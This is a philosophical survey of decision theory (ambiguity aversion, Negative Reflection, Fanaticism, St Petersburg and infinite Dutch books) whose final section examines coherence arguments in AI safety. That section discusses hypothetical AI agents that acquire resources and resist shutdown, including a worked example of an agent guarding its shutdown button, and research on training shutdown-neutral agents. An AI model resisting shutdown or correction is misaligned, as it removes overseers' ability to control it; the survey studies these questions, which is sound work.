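Someone who prefers known odds only to break ties escapes the pump, because she would not pay even a penny to bet on the known urn. Elga and Gustafsson do not count her as ambiguity-averse, since some expected-utility maximizers would choose the same way. Ellsberg was interested in people who would give up some money to avoid unknown odds.

Learning Elimination is harder to reject. Ellsberg's choices violate a different axiom, which concerns what a person prefers before she learns anything, and many theories that allow for ambiguity aversion are compatible with Learning Elimination. To reject it, the gambler would have to say that what her ticket would have paid in cases she has now ruled out can still matter to her.

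Resolute choice works better for her than it did for the grower. She can plan to swap if the colours match, since the two tickets are then equally good and swapping avoids the $1 charge, and to keep her ticket if they differ. Under this plan, she always gets what the known-urn ticket pays, and she is charged only when the colours differ. Viewed from the start, this is better than always keeping her ticket, so a resolute gambler benefits from hearing the announcement. But if the colours differ, she has to refuse a swap that she then prefers. Elga and Gustafsson cite existing criticisms of this kind of refusal, including Gustafsson's own, but add none.

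They also acknowledge that being open to a money pump does not by itself show that a preference is irrational. To show that ambiguity aversion is irrational, they would also need to show that suitable preferences without it are safe from money pumps, and to answer the general objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. Their result does count against Ellsberg's own defence of ambiguity aversion. He claimed that it would not lead people to choose dominated strategies, but under these conditions it does.

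The gambler's other option is to give up completeness and follow something like Bradley and Steele's permissive rule. She would then have no settled preference between many bets on the unknown urn and bets with known odds, so the 2026 pump would not apply to her. Elga and Gustafsson rely on Gustafsson's separate pumps against incomplete preferences, but those pumps fail if she, like the graduate, may follow Thornley's rule about options she has already turned down.

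## Negative Reflection and its critics

The gambler with Ellsberg's urns and the risk-averse grower can each foresee that, whatever they learn, they will no longer prefer the option they prefer now. Both violate what Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, calls Negative Reflection. The principle requires that if X is not better than Y given any possible answer to a question, then X is not better than Y now.

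Russell states the principle in terms of how good prospects are, but it applies in the same way to an agent's preferences. Its appeal is easiest to see when someone violates it. She picks the better of two prospects, already knowing that when she looks up the answer to some question, she will find that her choice wasn't better, whatever the answer is.

Positive Reflection is the matching principle for "at least as good". If X is at least as good as Y given every possible answer, then X is at least as good as Y now. For an agent that can compare every pair of prospects, the two principles are equivalent, because "X is not better than Y" then means that Y is at least as good as X. They differ only for agents with preferential gaps.

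Savage's Sure-Thing Principle is less demanding. In Russell's version, if X and Y are equally good when E is false, then X is at least as good as Y overall exactly when X is at least as good as Y given E. Applying this repeatedly yields Positive Reflection for any question with finitely many answers. But the principle has no bearing on a question with infinitely many answers, such as how often a coin will land tails before it first lands heads. Buchak's risk-averse agents and agents who ignore very small probabilities violate even this principle.

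### Why do the research?

Russell found that Hayden Wilkinson's 2022 argument for Fanaticism relies on Negative Reflection. Fanaticism is the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, however tiny, that probability of some larger finite good is better than the certainty of the smaller one. The issue affects practical choices, such as Russell's example of choosing between preventing thousands of cases of malaria and very slightly reducing the risk of an extreme catastrophe.

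Suppose someone denies Fanaticism. She thinks that, for some small probability p, a chance p of saving N lives is no better than saving one life for certain, however large N is. Wilkinson points out that much of the world's value lies outside her control and knowledge. Nobody knows, for example, how many people lived well in the ancient Indus Valley.

If she saves one life for certain, the chance that the world's total reaches a given level rises by the chance that everything else falls exactly one life short of it. If she takes a chance p of saving N lives, it rises by p times the chance that everything else falls short by N lives or fewer. When her uncertainty about everything else is spread widely enough, neighbouring totals are almost equally likely, and a large enough N makes the increase from the long shot bigger at every level. Once she counts the Indus Valley, the long shot is therefore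 at least as likely as the safe option to reach every level of goodness and more likely to reach some, so it stochastically dominates the safe option and is better.

Suppose archaeologists could find out exactly how things went in the Indus Valley. Whatever they found, she would add the same fixed amount to both options. It would be very strange if a fixed number of ancient lives, which she can't affect, changed which option is better. So she would conclude that the long shot is no better than the safe option, and she knows this in advance. "So why do the many years of research?" Wilkinson asks. He finds it more absurd to rank the long shot higher until the research is done than to accept Fanaticism.

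Negative Reflection makes her position look absurd. If it is true, she can't rationally rank the long shot higher now while knowing that no discovery would support that ranking. However, Russell shows that the principle is incompatible with Fanaticism, given stochastic dominance. It also causes problems in a much simpler case involving a single coin toss.

### A hike, a show and a sticker

Russell's example is a person choosing between a three-day wilderness hike and a moving one-person show. She has a preferential gap between them, and adding a free sticker to either would not close it. A fair coin will settle which she gets, under one of these arrangements:

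| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hike | Show |
| Sweetened | Hike and sticker | Show |
| Reversed | Show | Hike |

The sweetened prospect is better than the plain one, because it is better on heads and the same on tails. The plain and reversed prospects offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so they seem equally good. If so, the sweetened prospect is better than the reversed one. But given heads, the sweetened prospect is not better than the reversed one, because the hike with a sticker is not better than the show. Given tails, it is not better either, because the show is not better than the hike. Negative Reflection therefore implies that the sweetened prospect is not better than the reversed one.

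Philosophers call this problem opaque sweetening. Caspar Hare introduced it in "Take the Sugar" (2010). In his version, there are two things that the agent can't rank, and a coin toss determines which one goes in which of two closed boxes. One of the boxes also contains a small bonus. Hare thinks the agent should take the box with the bonus, even though she would not prefer its contents if she could see into both boxes.

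Russell would rather deny that any outcomes are incomparable, though he knows this is controversial. If the hike and the show are equally good, the sticker makes the sweetened prospect better given heads. If one is better than the other, the sweetened prospect is better given at least one side of the coin. Denying incomparability therefore removes the conflict, but it also implies that the graduate's options, law and the orchestra, are comparable.

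Others, including Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, deny that prospects with the same probabilities of the same outcomes must be equally good. The agent ultimately cares about how things turn out, and she knows that someone who had seen the coin would not rank the sweetened prospect above the reversed one. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) call this position deferentialist. It implies that the agent should care whether the hike goes with heads or with tails, even though she has no interest in coins.

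It may also force her to give up Transitivity. Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, considers the principle that an agent should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. The reversed prospect never does worse than the sweetened one, so under this principle she should not prefer the sweetened one. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate Transitivity if it obeys the principle. Such agents are already open to a money pump because of the gaps in their preferences, but Doody considers the pump against intransitive preferences more serious. The examples of the academic and the graduate support this, since the graduate's preferences never compel her to pay.

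The more standard response, according to Russell, is to reject Negative Reflection, as Robert Aumann and Ralf Bader do. On this view, the person should take the sweetened prospect. When the coin lands heads, she will have something no better than the show she would otherwise have had, but no worse either, so she has nothing to regret.

### When no outcome is better than any other

Someone who responds this way might still want to keep a weaker principle. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. This principle does not conflict with stochastic dominance. It allows the sweetened prospect to be better than the reversed one, because a hike with a sticker is better than a hike without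 one.

Negative Reflection implies Negative Dominance for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. If no outcome of one lottery is better than any outcome of the other, then the first lottery is not better given any answer to the question of what the two would yield. By Negative Reflection, it is therefore not better overall. So anyone who rejects Negative Dominance for such lotteries must also reject Negative Reflection.

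Lederman's main example is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has not settled how to trade one for the other. She has no preference between keeping what she owns and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she owns and trading two apples for four oranges. If she agrees to take part, a fair coin will decide which trade she makes. By Negative Dominance, she should not prefer taking part to keeping what she owns.

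But there is a good case for taking part. Suppose she considers any exchange rate reasonable, from one apple being worth four oranges to one orange being worth four apples. Each trade is a loss at some of these rates, but the lottery gains her one apple and one orange on average, which is an improvement at every rate. A common way to model gaps is to give the agent a set of utility functions, much like the committee of credences in Bradley and Steele's account, and to say that she prefers one option to another if it has higher expected utility on all of them, as the lottery does here.

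Lederman finds the other side at least as plausible. The consumer will take home the result of one trade or the other, not their average, and she prefers neither result to what she has. Models that use sets of utility functions all satisfy Independence, and Lederman proves that Independence conflicts with Negative Dominance if the agent has enough gaps of this kind. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence.

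Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps altogether. Suppose the life of an artist and the life of a banker are incomparable, and would still be incomparable if the artist earned slightly more. A coin toss will settle the careers of Patricia and a friend:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Patricia an artist, her friend a banker | Patricia a banker, her friend an artist |
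| Lottery 2 | Both better-paid artists | Both bankers |

Each outcome of Lottery 1 seems incomparable with each outcome of Lottery 2, so by Negative Dominance neither lottery is better. But Patricia has an even chance of being an artist or a banker under either lottery, and she would be better paid as an artist under Lottery 2. Lottery 2 is therefore better for her, and by the same reasoning it is better for her friend. If it is better for everyone affected, it is surely better overall.

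Tarsney and colleagues think that someone who wants to keep incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. This is especially so for someone who thinks of a gap as indecision between several complete rankings, because a lottery can be better on all the rankings even if none of its outcomes is better on all of them. But giving up Negative Dominance rules out the deferentialist position, because an agent who compares two options on each side of the coin, and refuses to prefer one that is better on neither side, is also committed to Negative Dominance. A person with gaps therefore has a reason to reject Negative Reflection that does not depend on opaque sweetening.

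### A ticket worth more than any prize

The conflict with Fanaticism does not depend on gaps. The clearest example is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if the coin lands heads on the first toss, and the payout doubles with each additional toss needed.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and prefers one prospect to another whenever it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. A version of the game that stops after n tosses, and pays nothing if none of them lands heads, is worth n dollars to her, because the kth toss adds (1/2ᵏ) × 2ᵏ = $1 to the average payout. She prefers the full game to every such version, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum. Yet the game always pays a finite sum, so she would not give up something she valued above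 every amount of money, such as true love, for a ticket. No sure thing is therefore worth exactly as much to her as the ticket.

Suppose Lin holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game whose result she hasn't heard. The ticket is better than each of its possible outcomes, so any result will disappoint her. A dealer will tell her the result and then offer, for $100, to swap her ticket for one to a separate St Petersburg game. If she pays him $50 now, he will go away.

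Lin reasons backward from the end. If she learned that her ticket had won $16, she would pay the $100 and swap, because a fresh ticket is worth more to her than $116. She would do the same after any other win, however large. So if she refuses to pay the $50, she will end up with the other ticket less $100. Before she hears the result, the two tickets are equally good to her, so she would rather have her own less $50, and she pays. But she could have listened to the result, turned down the swap and kept both her ticket and the $50.

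Her payment meets Gustafsson's standard for exploitation, and the argument needs only the weaker form of backward induction. Good's theorem does not apply to her case because its proof compares finite averages, and a St Petersburg ticket has an infinite average payoff.

Lin would be safe if her utilities had an upper limit. Suppose she thought no sum better than $1,024. The ticket would then be worth $11 to her: $10 from the first ten tosses and $1 from the small chance that the coin lands tails ten times in a row. She would not pay $100 for another ticket, whatever the result. If the dealer asked only $1 for the swap, she would want to hear the result first, so that she could swap after winning $2, $4 or $8 and keep any larger prize.

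A resolute Lin could also listen and then keep her ticket. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because it means decision theory should guide only one special choice, adopting a plan. The plan would also require her to keep a ticket she knows is worth $16 when she could pay $100 for one worth more to her than any sum of money.

### Russell's proof

Lin's case depends on how she values money, but Russell's Theorem 6 shows more generally that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that Fanaticism is false.

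If Fanaticism is true, there is a sequence of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … that improve so fast that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on. Each of these gambles otherwise yields a neutral outcome, which Russell takes to be x₁. Let prospect X yield xₘ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss m, which has probability 1/2ᵐ. X is at least as good as a 1/2ᵐ chance of xₘ with the neutral outcome otherwise, and that gamble is better than xₘ₋₁ for certain. This holds for every m above 1, so X is better than each of its own outcomes.

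Someone else tosses a second coin until it lands heads. Prospect Y yields xₙ₊₁ if the first heads comes on toss n. Y therefore has the same probabilities as X, but each outcome is one place further along the sequence. Y is better than X by stochastic dominance.

We can then ask when the second coin first lands heads. Given any answer, Y amounts to a single outcome from the sequence. X depends only on the first coin, so it is still better than that outcome. Y is therefore not better than X given any answer, and by Negative Reflection it can't be better before we learn the answer. This contradicts the result from stochastic dominance.

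Wilkinson's 2022 argument relies on both stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection, so its premises can't all be true. Giving up Negative Reflection alone would not remove the difficulty, because X is strictly better than Y given every answer, and so the case also violates Positive Reflection, which is compatible with gaps.

### McGee's infinite Dutch book

In 1999 Vann McGee described another way to exploit someone whose utilities have no upper limit, using infinitely many bets. A simple set with this structure again depends on when a coin first lands heads. The table gives the utility that each of the first three bets would gain or lose an agent:

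| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 |

Each bet has positive expected utility. For Bet 1, it is −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4. In each later bet, the loss is one unit larger than the previous bet's gain, and the gain is one more than twice the loss. If the agent accepts them all, she loses 1 overall no matter which toss first lands heads, because she wins one bet (or none, if the first toss lands heads) and loses the next. The converse Dutch book theorem does not exclude this, because it covers only finite sets of bets. An agent with bounded utilities would be safe from it, since the stakes have to grow without limit.

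This is weaker evidence of irrationality than Lin's payment. However many bets the agent accepts, she would do better by her own preferences to accept one more, but if she accepts them all, she is sure to lose. Every plan is therefore worse than some other plan, as in Gustafsson's endless series of offers. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne pointed out that such situations can arise when infinitely many strategies are available, and Russell and Isaacs agree that choosing a dominated strategy is then not especially blameworthy. Lin does not have this excuse, because her plan is worse than listening to the result and keeping her ticket, which no other plan dominates.

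### What the value of information supports

Russell defends Positive Reflection with an argument that appeals to information and does not rely on a sequence of choices. Suppose an agent can take an option or leave it. She can also adopt the policy of taking it only if, given the answer to some question, taking it is at least as good as leaving it. This policy uses more information than simply leaving the option, so it ought to be at least as good.

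Now suppose Positive Reflection fails, so that taking the option is at least as good as leaving it given every answer, but not before she learns the answer. The policy will always lead her to take the option, so it is equivalent to taking it and therefore not as good as leaving it. She would do worse by using the information than by ignoring it, which Russell finds absurd.

The parallel argument for Negative Reflection is much weaker. The person with the coin might adopt the policy of choosing the sweetened prospect only if it turns out to be better than the reversed one. It never does, so she ends up with the reversed prospect, which she likes less. But this policy treats the reversed prospect as the default for no reason. She could instead choose the sweetened prospect unless the reversed one turns out to be better. That never happens either, so she would always get the sweetened prospect,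 and looking at the coin would give her no reason to change her choice.

She can still choose badly after looking. If she picked the show after heads and the hike after tails, she would end up with the reversed prospect and lose her chance of a sticker. Her preferences allow this plan but don't require it, and Petersen's rule for agents with gaps would exclude it because it was worse than another plan at the start. Lin, by contrast, could keep her ticket after hearing the result only by refusing a swap that she strictly prefers. The value of information therefore counts against Lin, the grower and the gambler with Ellsberg's urns, but not against someone who violates Negative Reflection only because of a gap.

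Russell and Isaacs use similar arguments for what they call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. It combines Positive Reflection with the requirement that if X is also strictly better than Y given some answer, X is strictly better now. They adapt an example from Arntzenius, in which a friend who shares your preferences and initial beliefs learns something he isn't allowed to tell you, but can advise you what to do. It seems obvious that you should follow his advice. But if Lin's friend had heard the result of her game, he would advise her to pay $100 for the other ticket, whatever the result was, and she would refuse.

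The same example supports the ordinary Sure-Thing Principle, and Russell and Isaacs see no good reason to accept the argument only for questions with finitely many answers. Questions with infinitely many answers are common. For example, no finite list covers every way things might look outside a window. They concede that not every argument for the finite principle extends so easily; the argument from what happens in the long run and the argument from bets made all at once may not.

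### Keeping unbounded utilities

A drawback of accepting the Countable Sure-Thing Principle is that it rules out a sequence of prospects that keeps doubling in value for ever. It does allow infinite differences in value. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who always prefers a higher chance of visiting the aquarium and considers her chance of visiting the park only to break ties. Her preferences violate Continuity but satisfy the principle.

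McGee himself thought this kind of limit unreasonable. If utility is bounded, there must be some future date for which a person would give up a thousand years of perfect happiness, starting then, for a Snickers bar today. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne give the example of Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences seem perfectly coherent to them. Russell and Isaacs feel the force of both examples, and feel it even more when the question is how many people one could save from harm, but they are not sure what to think.

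Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne also reply to the pump, much as Buchak does, that an agent in Lin's position can't control what her later self will do. Russell and Isaacs answer that this has nothing to do with infinity, so if it excuses Lin, it also excuses ordinary violations of the Sure-Thing Principle, including the grower's. This is a good answer to someone who wants to defend both expected utility theory and unbounded utilities, but it gives Buchak no reason to change her view, because she already accepts such excuses.

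Keeping the finite principle and rejecting the infinite one may seem more promising. Russell finds this unprincipled, since the arguments for the two are so similar, but he shows that it could give Wilkinson much of what he wanted. The Sure-Thing Principle and the irrelevance of fixed background lives, combined with some assumptions about comparability and compensation, imply Fanaticism about either good outcomes or bad ones. Russell illustrates this with the utility function u(n) = −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives. Adding k unaffected lives multiplies every expected utility by 2⁻ᵏ, so it never changes a ranking. The utility of happy lives stays between −1 and 0. But if negative values of n represent unhappy lives, their utilities are −2, −4, −8 and so on without limit, so a tiny risk of enough unhappy lives outweighs any fixed loss.

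Wilkinson has since tried to repair his own argument. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he grants that Fanaticism and stochastic dominance are incompatible with a Sure-Thing Principle that covers infinitely many answers. He replaces it with a narrower principle, which applies only if every answer leaves the agent comparing the same two options, with some fixed amount added to or subtracted from both. If X is at least as good as Y in that comparison, then X is at least as good as Y before the agent learns the answer.

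The Indus Valley case fits this description, because each discovery would add the same number of lives to the safe option and the long shot. The St Petersburg tickets do not fit it, because what Lin learns about her ticket changes the gap between her options. If it has won $4, she compares $4 with a fresh ticket, and if it has won $8, she compares $8 with a fresh ticket. The narrower principle therefore does not apply, and no contradiction follows. Wilkinson thinks the restriction is well motivated, because a comparison of two options should depend on the difference between them, and adding the same amount to both does not change that difference.

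This gives Wilkinson a reason to accept the narrow principle without the broad one. But Lin still pays $50 to avoid hearing how her game turned out, and the narrow principle doesn't determine whether that payment is rational. A fanatic who follows Wilkinson must still explain why it is.

The repaired argument also needs the safe option and the long shot to be comparable. If the safe option is at least as good as the long shot given every discovery, the narrow principle implies that it is at least as good now, which contradicts stochastic dominance. But if neither option is at least as good as the other, the principle does not apply. The original argument ruled out this possibility by using the negative form of reflection, which the value of information supports least.

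Christian Tarsney uses this to defend a theory on which one prospect is better than another only if it stochastically dominates it. The long shot and the safe option are then incomparable on their own, but the long shot is better if the agent's uncertainty about the Indus Valley is wide enough. The theory violates Negative Reflection but satisfies Positive Reflection, because if one prospect is at least as likely as another to reach every level of goodness whatever the answer is, it is also at least as likely to do so overall. Nor does the theory require Lin to swap her ticket, since a fresh ticket less $100 might pay less than the prize she has just heard about. But Russell calls its rejection of Fanaticism half-hearted, because it does not count the long shot as worse either. It also leaves a great many prospects unranked. Without background uncertainty, it does not even rank a 99 per cent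 chance of saving a million lives above saving one life for certain.

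## Whether advanced AI agents will be coherent and want information

For almost twenty years, some writers on AI safety have used money pumps and Dutch books to predict that capable AI agents will not be exploitable and so will act as expected-utility maximizers. Someone could accept this prediction and deny that exploitable preferences are irrational, or think them irrational and expect machines to have them anyway. An academic with cyclic preferences, for example, may be irrational and still do well in life because no dean ever offers her the trades that would exploit her. Whether anyone offers the trades makes no difference to Gustafsson's argument, since he judges her preferences by what could happen to her, but it matters for predicting how a machine will behave.

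### The coherence argument

The prediction goes back to Stephen Omohundro's writing in 2007 and 2008 on self-improving AI systems. He argued that a system can represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. Because an AI system consists of code, it could find these faults and rewrite itself to remove them. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument further, with examples such as an agent that spends a cent to get a switch flipped and another cent to get it flipped back. He thinks many separate theorems, about belief as well as preference, point to expected utility as the way to avoid such behaviour. He also thinks an agent will at least look coherent if enough work has gone into making it capable.

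People who make this coherence argument usually also expect an agent that maximizes expected utility to acquire resources and to resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals, since resources and survival help with almost any goal.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) divides the argument into three premises. The premises are that money pumps or similar arguments support every axiom of expected utility theory, that AI systems about as capable as people will not be exploitable, and that knowing a system maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three but thinks weaker versions are worth defending.

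### What the theorems establish

In 2023 Thornley argued that the theorem the coherence argument relies on does not exist. It would have to state that any agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect a list of axioms with a utility function, but they don't involve losses. The Dutch book theorems do, but they restrict only an agent's credences, and an agent with coherent credences could still have the academic's preferences.

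The closest candidate is Wald's complete class theorem, which concerns policies, or rules for what to do after each possible observation. Under the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

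One critic answered Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and no round trip makes it pay a positive total. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1, or the three moves would form a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which falls far short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem also assumes Completeness, as the critic had admitted, because an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences.

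The critic agreed that avoiding dominated strategies does not by itself imply expected utility maximisation. But he thought it unreasonable to expect a plain-English account of a theorem to list every assumption, and he said that others had already raised the substance of Thornley's objection. In his view, an argument that AI is dangerous must first show that AI systems will have goals at all, and the plausible arguments for that do not rely on coherence. By the end, the two agreed that Completeness needs a separate defence, and they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

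As the graduate's case showed, an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses by remembering what it has turned down, so it has no obvious reason to fill those gaps. Bales, who treats preferences as dispositions to choose, suspects that a money pump for Completeness does work when the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour. But he doesn't develop the argument.

His main objection to the first premise concerns Continuity, for which Gustafsson has no ordinary money pump. A system that treated infinite suffering as infinitely bad would pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of it. A swindler might promise such a system an infinite benefit in return for £100. But there would probably be better ways to use £100 in pursuit of infinite benefits, so a capable system could violate Continuity without becoming easy to cheat. One can still model the agent mathematically without Continuity,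 though Bales worries that such a model would allow too many kinds of behaviour to be informative.

### What training would have to reward

The argument for expecting advanced AI agents to be unexploitable is that developers work hard to make their systems competent, keep the best ones and increasingly use AI to improve them. Paying to get back something it could have kept makes an agent look incompetent, so this process should remove that behavior.

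Bales replies that some successful institutions remain exploitable. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board's preferences therefore form a cycle like the academic's, although no member's do. Either such cycles do companies little harm in practice, or majority voting has benefits that make up for them.

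The benefits of being unexploitable are also smaller than they seem. An exploiter has to know about the agent's inconsistent preferences and have the goods needed to exploit them. Someone that determined could instead lie to the agent or threaten it, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against either. Making an agent coherent also takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities. For an agent with a detailed picture of the world, maximizing expected utility exactly would take more computation than any machine could carry out.

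Coherence has a further drawback if an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose the system has cyclic preferences over A, B and C, like the academic. To make its successor coherent, it would have to change at least one preference, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original system's preferences. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects some pressure towards immunity, mostly in situations that a system often meets.

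Grace (2021) defends a prediction of this weaker kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that incoherence creates an incentive for change. An incoherent agent may have reason to reform itself, its makers may have reason to improve it, and coherent rivals may outcompete it. Her example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't use the classes it paid extra for. If the assistant would rather not waste money, it has a reason to change how it makes these decisions.

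Training produces this pressure only if the loss lowers the reward. Suppose developers reward the assistant separately for each conversation, and it upgrades in one conversation and accepts the discount in another. Both rewards may be high even though the two decisions together waste money, so training would not tend to correct them. If the assistant instead manages one budget over many decisions, and its reward depends on what is left at the end, every wasted dollar lowers its reward. Even then, training would remove only the inconsistencies that come up often enough to affect the reward, and it would make the assistant consistent only about what the reward measures.

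Training could also remove preferential gaps without anyone exploiting the agent. If a reward assigns each outcome a single number, for any two outcomes, either one scores higher or they score the same. An agent that learned to choose exactly according to these scores would have no preferential gaps. Completeness might therefore come from the way developers score outcomes, even if no money pump gives the agent a reason to adopt it.

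Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) argue that agents may learn to avoid shutdown even if training never rewards them for it. Their model assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to perform perfectly in training. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation, we can exchange its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Shutdown is then no longer best, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. Since there may be many such states, most of the possible reward functions favour staying on.

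Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training also affects behaviour in new situations. A person who has learned what theft is can be relied on not to steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. He thinks current AI systems generalize similarly, though imperfectly, so it is implausible to assume that all these reward functions are equally likely. The model shows that good performance in training is logically compatible with avoiding shutdown, but the likelihood of such behaviour depends on what the agent has learned from training, which the model leaves out.

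### Utility functions without dangerous goals

Rohin Shah has argued that a perfectly coherent agent need not be dangerous. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact twitches it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so learning that an agent maximizes one doesn't tell us whether it will gather resources or resist shutdown.

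As with the academic, redescribing the outcomes can make a money-pumped agent's choices count as coherent. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. It may have valued each item most when it acquired it.

Grace answers that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out any. She also distinguishes an agent that is coherent from one that an observer could merely describe as coherent. Two parked cars, each with a couple inside, illustrate the difference. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but the second will probably move once its passengers settle their argument. Similarly, if the twitching creature has real but conflicting preferences, it has a reason to change even though some utility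 function fits its behaviour.

Grace expects such changes to make agents more effective at pursuing goals they already have. If an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue ones and sometimes at fifteen, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades. It will then stop wasting balls, just as a company would waste less if it stopped rotating among three chief executives with different plans. But she does not know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. And if a system has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it directly.

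Her reply weakens Shah's objection, but it relies on claims about what AI systems will want to begin with. Bales likewise thinks the prediction becomes informative only with restrictions on the agent's utility function. An agent that gains one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, at any time and in any place, might well seek resources and try to survive, mostly because of the content of its goal. If researchers knew a system had such a goal, they would have reason to worry even if its preferences were slightly incoherent.

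Thorstad accepts that survival helps with many goals taken one at a time, but a system could also care about human welfare, and it might then prefer shutdown to causing a disaster. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the criticism further in "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), arguing that rational agents need not follow expected utility theory and that the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose that developers hold AI systems to standards suited to the systems' social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant.

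### Preferential gaps and shutdown

If capable agents can have preferential gaps, developers might make use of them. In 2024 Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button has a reason to interfere if it has any preference between staying on and shutting down. Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. If the chance of a press is 50 per cent when the agent leaves the button alone and 10 per cent when it guards the button, leaving it alone is worth 7 and guarding it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If the values were reversed, the agent would press the button itself, which would raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent.

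An indifferent agent would have no such reason, but the prospect of one more dollar would give it a preference, whereas an agent with a preferential gap can still have no preference after the dollar is added. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. A trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. An agent that makes money for its owner would prefer earning $3 to earning $2 if it will shut down at noon either way. But it would have no preference between earning $2 before shutting down at noon and earning $3 before shutting down at midnight, even if either amount were a dollar higher.

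Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. For example, suppose an agent has two plans:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Output if shutdown is early | Output if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 4 | 10 |
| Spend some effort guarding the button | 10% | 3 | 9 |

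An ordinary maximizer values the first plan at 7 and the second at 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4, so it guards the button. The POST-agent compares the plans separately for each shutdown time. Working normally produces one unit more in both cases, so the agent works normally. It can still plan for the future, because it prefers to have produced more if shutdown comes late. But it won't give up any output to make late shutdown more likely. This protects the button only because guarding it reduces output. If guarding took no effort, the agent would have no preference against it.

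In *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, train agents to behave in this way. Their agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of game, which encourages it to vary. According to Thorstad, the team scores an agent's neutrality by the formula

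Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l), summed over the possible lengths l.

With two possible game lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer game nine times in ten scores about 0.47. The team also scores usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. But these are small artificial worlds, and choosing randomly between two game lengths is only indirect evidence that a large system would let people turn it off. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a more direct test, which inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work.

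Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. He compares them to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail, and a neutral agent similarly ignores how its actions affect the length of the game. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, but still gets the maximum score for usefulness because the measure takes the game's length as given. The team acknowledges that this is not usefulness in the ordinary sense.

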